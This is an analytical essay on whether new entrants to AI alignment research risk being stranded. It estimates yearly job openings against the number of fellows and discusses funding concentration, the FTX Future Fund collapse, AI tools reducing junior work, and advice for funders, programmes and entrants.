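Nobody knows how many entrants to alignment research are stranded. Programmes reject far more people than they accept, some fellows go on to further fellowships, and employers advertise few jobs for beginners. But the published data on fellows do not show whether those who left the field wanted to stay, or how much pay and seniority they lost by leaving.

Rejected applicants are even harder to track. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in 2026. Almost all encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, whose courses many applicants had already taken. Some organisations did much better. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and MATS gave one person who reached its final stage detailed comments on a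 work test. A shared database of promising rejected applicants was in preparation but not yet public.

Most people rejected after a single application are not stranded, because they have lost only hours or days and still have their job or degree. The risk is greater for people who keep trying for years. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 post, Garg mentions several years of applying for short research jobs, followed by months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety. Someone in that position might find a good job next month, or might have to start again elsewhere at a lower level. Either way, they would not appear in any programme's alumni figures until a programme accepted them.

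Past fellowships alone are not enough to identify who is at risk of being stranded. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists one participant who already had a doctorate on AI alignment and had completed two other fellowships, LASR and MATS. He may have chosen a third because it suited his research, or because he could not find a long-term job.

Engineers can probably leave most easily, while people who gave up senior jobs or specialised in a narrow theoretical question have more to lose. A long fellowship probably makes leaving harder. A fellow who finishes MATS and takes a 12-month extension will have been away from their old occupation for about 15 months before they need a job, and a survey could count them as working in the field throughout that time.

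## Decisions for staffing alignment research

Nobody has counted the people stranded in alignment research, so funders, programmes and employers have to plan using rough estimates and the experience of other fields. Bioinformatics is the best documented of those fields, but it only partly resembles alignment research.

### How far the comparison with bioinformatics holds

| | Bioinformatics, about 1995–2005 | Alignment research, 2026 | Effect on the risk of stranding |
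|---|---|---|---|
| Source of demand | Drug and genomics companies, later universities | AI companies, and charities that rely on donations | Raises it |
| Length of training | Two years for a master's, over five for a doctorate | Three months for a fellowship, often a year or more in all | Lowers it |
| Number of funders | Dozens of companies and several public agencies | One funder provides over half the donated money | Raises it |
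| Value of skills elsewhere | Good, but weaker just after the dot-com crash | Very good for engineers, poor for some specialists | Lowers it for engineers |
| Speed of change | Some specialist skills became routine within a decade | Some company teams changed how they work within three years | Raises it |

Share prices helped to pay for hiring in both bioinformatics and alignment research. But drug companies expected to sell what their bioinformaticians helped to find, and when sequencing became cheaper, laboratories needed analysts regardless of the stock market. AI companies have a similar need for some alignment research, because customers do not want a model that ignores instructions. Charities are in a weaker position because their income depends on what a few donors consider important, and a donor can lose interest while plenty of work remains.

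Short training is alignment research's biggest advantage. The organizers of a fellowship with three cohorts a year can see how one cohort fared before choosing the next year's fellows. The advantage disappears if nobody checks how fellows fared, or if fellows who cannot find a job move to another fellowship and so are never counted as surplus.

Researchers who can train and test language models can leave the field fairly easily, but people who organise courses and fellowships may find it harder. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends organising work but warns that the experience is worth relatively little outside AI safety.

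In an ordinary year, someone who leaves alignment research probably loses less than a new bioinformatics PhD did in 2003. A sharp fall in the value of AI companies would be much worse for them, because it could reduce donations, company hiring and outside demand for machine learning skills at once. The obvious alternative employers were also cutting back for physicists in 1970 and for bioinformaticians after the dot-com crash.

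### How many openings to expect

The openings formula multiplies the number of lasting posts by the sum of the growth and exit rates. All three inputs are uncertain for alignment research, and the calculation has to cover AI safety as a whole because most of the figures do.

The 2025 headcount found about 1,100 full-time staff. Some were on short grants, so the number of lasting posts could have been as low as 800. But 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Many people in the field never took one of those courses, which suggests that the headcount was much too low. A reasonable range is 800 to 3,000 posts, with a central estimate of 1,500.

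In the same headcount, jobs grew by 21% to 30% a year, so 25% is a sensible middle value. 80,000 Hours puts growth between 2017 and 2025 at 3,000%, an average of about 54% a year, but a field that starts with a few dozen people can grow quickly without adding many jobs. The high value is 50%, and the low value is zero, the growth rate when donors stop increasing their budgets. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of people who leave the field each year, so the calculation uses 5%, 8% and 13%. The 13% is the share of American chemists who published their final paper in a given year.

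The table shows the openings per year when one input changes and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting posts (800, 1,500 or 3,000) | 264 | 495 | 990 |
| Growth (0%, 25% or 50%) | 120 | 495 | 870 |
| Exits (5%, 8% or 13%) | 450 | 495 | 570 |
| All three together | 40 | 495 | 1,890 |

According to 80,000 Hours, two organisations that support newcomers estimate that 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will train in 2026. If 300 of these 2,300 places go to people taking their second fellowship of the year, there will be 2,000 individual fellows. If a fifth of them want to return to a degree or an old job, 1,600 will be looking for posts. Under the middle estimate, there are openings for 31% of them, or 23% if experienced outsiders take a quarter of the openings. The results range from one opening for every 40 people,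 with every input at its low value, to more openings than fellows, with every input at its high value.

Growth matters most, slightly more than the number of posts, and is the only input that can turn negative. If the field shrank by 20% in a year, the 8% of staff who leave anyway would not cover the cuts, so another 180 would lose their jobs and compete with the fellows. A careful census could establish how many posts there are, but not what donors and companies will do next year. In the middle case, the number of posts would have to double every year for all 1,600 people to find a place.

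Rapid growth is possible. The amounts listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to donors from a charity that runs a funding website, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice, and the largest funder's 2026 figure covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Hiring also lags behind funding, since organisations such as METR could pay for more staff but could not find them. Still, if much of the increase goes to salaries, 25% may be too cautious.

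### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Alignment research has already lost a major funder. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks of AI, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). In November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned in an open letter saying the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

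One grantee, Korbinian Kettnaker, had started a four-year doctorate at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He could not, and he left the next day with his place on hold for the rest of the academic year. He lost about four months, but someone in their third year would have lost far more.

People who had already received their money were also at risk. American bankruptcy law can allow creditors to recover payments made in the 90 days before a company files. One recipient of more than $150,000 was trying to return it, and a lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. By April 2023 none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years from its bankruptcy to make one. A student who had spent a grant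 on rent and fees could not know whether they would have to repay it.

The other large funder of this work, Open Philanthropy, responded by temporarily pausing most of its own long-term funding, although it kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It also invited affected grantees to apply for help and let them reuse their old proposals. But it warned that its standards were likely to rise and that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. People whose cases were not urgent could wait six weeks or longer for an answer.

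Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 for individual grantees' career transition plans, about 0.6% of what the Future Fund had spent by June 2022. This was a useful precedent, but grantees could not have counted on it in advance. A second large funder also protected them less than they might have expected, because the shock that closed the Future Fund made Open Philanthropy more cautious.

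### How concentrated funding is now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 72% of the money in Manifund's list for 2025 and 54% of the money expected for 2026. Economists often measure concentration by dividing one by the sum of the funders' squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is less than two for 2025 and about three for 2026.

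Even three is probably too high a count, because the same people are behind several funds. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest, and both men are backing a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. An institute with grants from all three funds could lose most of its income if one donor had a bad year.

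Much of this money also depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic listed in November 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

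If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the founders' pledge would shrink to about $22 billion. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to fall that much in value within two years. One relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. Donors may find that reassuring, but fellows could still lose their stipends.

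Smaller funders can close or cut back even without a crash. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship and is not taking applications this autumn. BlueDot now makes many of the small grants, including career transition grants of up to $200,000. It decides on those in 12 days on average, which is much faster than a six-week wait, but Coefficient is one of BlueDot's main supporters too.

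### AI systems and junior research work

The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that could build whole software features on their own. Experienced engineers got more out of these agents because they could recognize badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone then had to rewrite it.

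At the time of the interviews, technical organisations still mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Most expected that people who could open new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. The managers interviewed know their own teams well, but their forecasting record is untested. MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up when a reader asked about it.

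Anthropic made much the same argument a year later, when it opened its Residency for senior people. It said that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in AI research. Anthropic sells those models and was trying to attract senior applicants, so it had an incentive to make this argument. Yet it has kept recruiting newcomers. The *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from it, and has added mentors in a wider range of subjects. Anthropic evidently still finds newcomers useful, at least the very few it selects.

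Cheaper experiments could also create more work for people who know which experiments to run. Suppose a project costs $100,000, of which $70,000 pays for coding and running experiments and $30,000 pays for a senior researcher to choose them and check the results. An institute with $1 million can do ten projects. If AI systems cut the cost of coding and running experiments to $10,000, each project costs $40,000 and the institute can do 25. Its spending on senior researchers rises from $300,000 to $750,000, while its spending on coding and running experiments falls from $700,000 to $250,000. Cheap sequencing similarly shifted effort in biology from producing data to analysing it.

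But the institute can do 25 projects only if it finds two and a half times as much senior time, which the field already lacks. Otherwise, it still does ten projects and spends even less on junior work. Beginners therefore gain from cheaper experiments only if they can learn to direct them. Researchers have traditionally learned judgement by spending years on the kind of work that AI systems are taking over. However, a fellow with good AI tools could plan and finish several small projects in the time one used to take, and could learn faster by making more mistakes.

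Nobody knows which effect will be larger, but both are reasons for the same kind of training. A fellowship should have fellows choose between possible experiments, explain the choice, and find errors in an AI system's work. Teaching them mainly to code experiments someone else designed prepares them for the jobs employers expect to cut first.

### Senior recruits and the Anthropic Residency

Training beginners to supervise others takes years, so some organisations are trying to recruit people who already can. The Anthropic Residency, whose latest application round closed on 22 November 2026, takes professors, founders and senior engineers and does not require a background in machine learning. Each resident works with an Anthropic mentor on a problem outlined by the company's researchers, and has time set aside for study. Anthropic points out that many senior people in the field, including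 many of its own, began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

A six-month resident costs between $175,000 and $250,000, the same as nine to 13 MATS stipends. This could still be good value, because if ten residents a year stayed in the field and each supervised two junior researchers, employers with enough money could fill 20 more junior posts. The short stay is also low-risk for a professor on sabbatical, who can go back to a permanent job. A founder who has sold or closed a company has less to return to, but probably has more savings.

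It is too early to know whether the residents will relieve the shortage. They will use mentors' time before they can supervise anyone themselves. They may also face the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured, although their experience of managing people may carry over better than technical knowledge, which is a possibility the study did not test. The successful physicists at Anthropic are weak evidence that the residents will succeed, since physicists who tried to switch fields and failed do not work there.

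The benefit may also stay inside one company. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco, and most of its full-time research jobs require moving there. A resident who stays might supervise only Anthropic staff, while small institutes and universities remain short of mentors. Charities could fund similar residencies at independent institutes, on the condition that residents who stay on supervise at least two newcomers.

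### Leaving for general AI development

Anthropic hopes that residents will be able to continue in AI research full-time, there or elsewhere. It does not say that the research has to be about safety, and many people in the field care a great deal about the difference. A fellow who can't find a job in alignment research may get a well-paid one making AI systems more capable. That fellow is not stranded, but a donor who paid for the fellowship may feel that the money was wasted, or worse, that it helped speed up the technology whose risks it was meant to reduce. According to 80,000 Hours, some people already believe that the field as a whole has done more harm than good, partly by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be.

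The harm from one such move depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired. Leading AI companies can offer some staff millions of dollars, so they can usually fill a vacancy with someone else. If Clay's rough estimate of 4.5% applied to all 2,000 research fellows of 2026, about 90 would join those companies outside the safety teams. They would probably have little effect on the pace of AI. The effect would be larger if the fellowship had taught them rare skills, so a programme that trains unusually good engineers should take the objection more seriously than one that teaches the basics.

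Some jobs are hard to classify as either safety work or product work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from the field's largest funder to a job helping to design Claude's character, which affects both how safely the model behaves and how good a product it is. General engineers can also move to a safety team later, since AI companies often fill safety jobs with their own engineers.

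A programme that discouraged fellows from taking these jobs would do more harm than good, because it would leave some of them stranded while the companies hired other people. It should report such moves separately, so that donors can decide whether to count them as a success. Some fellows would refuse this kind of job on principle, which rules out their best-paid option however marketable their skills are. They need help finding work in places such as hospitals, banks or government.

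### If there is little time

Some people in the field expect AI systems to transform the world within a few years. If they are right, there is a serious argument for training as many people as possible now and accepting that some will be stranded. If programmes wait for long-term jobs to appear, the research could come too late. A few researchers produce far more than the rest, and they are hard to identify in advance, so a programme that admits more people is more likely to include them. The harm to the others would be real, but small compared with the harm that good research might prevent.

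The argument depends on extra trainees producing extra research soon. They need supervision to do that, and supervisors are already scarce. If a mentor can supervise two people properly, assigning six may well produce less useful work. A short timeline is also a reason to favour people who need the least training, such as experienced engineers, over graduates who need several years. If the forecast is wrong, the people who made it keep their jobs and the entrants suffer most of the harm.

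A funder that accepts the argument, and considers the work urgent enough to risk other people's careers, can still afford to support those who have to leave the field. In the middle estimate above, about 1,100 of the 1,600 people looking for posts would not find one. Giving each of them $6,000 a month for three months would cost about $20 million, or 1% of the donations expected in 2026. The cost would be lower in practice because some would not need the support.

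Three months' pay will not restore lost seniority, so a person who gave up a senior job might need more. Guaranteed money could also attract people who do not seriously intend to stay, although few would give up a good salary for a stipend just to collect it. The FTX collapse suggests that a separate organisation should hold the exit money from the start, because most people may need it just when the funder fails.

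### Choices for funders, programmes, employers and entrants

Funders should put more of their new money into posts for people who can supervise, and expand beginners' fellowships only as entry-level openings grow. The middle estimate is more than three fellows for every opening. If growth is much faster than 25%, this caution would leave posts empty, but funders could correct the mistake fairly quickly because a three-month fellowship can expand within a few months. Funders can also create posts by paying for new organisations. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. However, each new group will need experienced managers and may take them from an existing one.

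A funder can also make its grantees less dependent on itself. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. That protects its grantees from some of the risks described above, but it also cuts them off from the largest new source of money. A simpler option is for an institute to hold a year's salaries in reserve. It can then give its staff proper notice if a donor withdraws, but it will hire fewer people this year.

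Training programmes could help with the shortage of supervisors by offering more of their places to experienced people. There seems to be no lack of candidates, since professionals with an average of 15 years' experience have struggled to get in. But today's beginners will be the supervisors of 2030, so a field that stopped training them would run short of supervisors later. Programmes should therefore keep some places for beginners, though fewer than now, and provide real supervision with each one. They could also train people for gaps that employers have named. MATS's interviewees suggested giving technical fellows practice with large shared codebases and placing policy fellows in government offices, where they can learn how decisions are made.

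The most useful thing employers can do is hire some juniors, even though supervising them takes time. If every organisation waits for people who need no supervision, nobody trains new researchers. An employer could reasonably object that it would pay for the training and then lose the person to a richer company, as Becker's theory predicts. Funders can meet that objection by paying for the supervisor's time as well as the junior's salary. AI companies have less excuse, since they have the most money and gain the most from a larger supply of experienced researchers.

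Entrants can do little about the number of posts, but they can limit their losses. Kettnaker's case is a good reason not to leave a job or start a degree until the first payment has arrived. Asking who funds the funder also helps, because a fellowship and the institute that might offer a job afterwards may both depend on Coefficient. Someone with a permanent job should ask for leave before resigning, and set a date to stop applying if nothing has worked. The main drawback of this caution is that people who keep up an old career have less time for the projects and contacts that lead to a job. For an engineer who could find similar work within weeks, spending six months full-time on the move may be better. A lawyer or hospital manager giving up a senior post has much more reason to make sure they can return.
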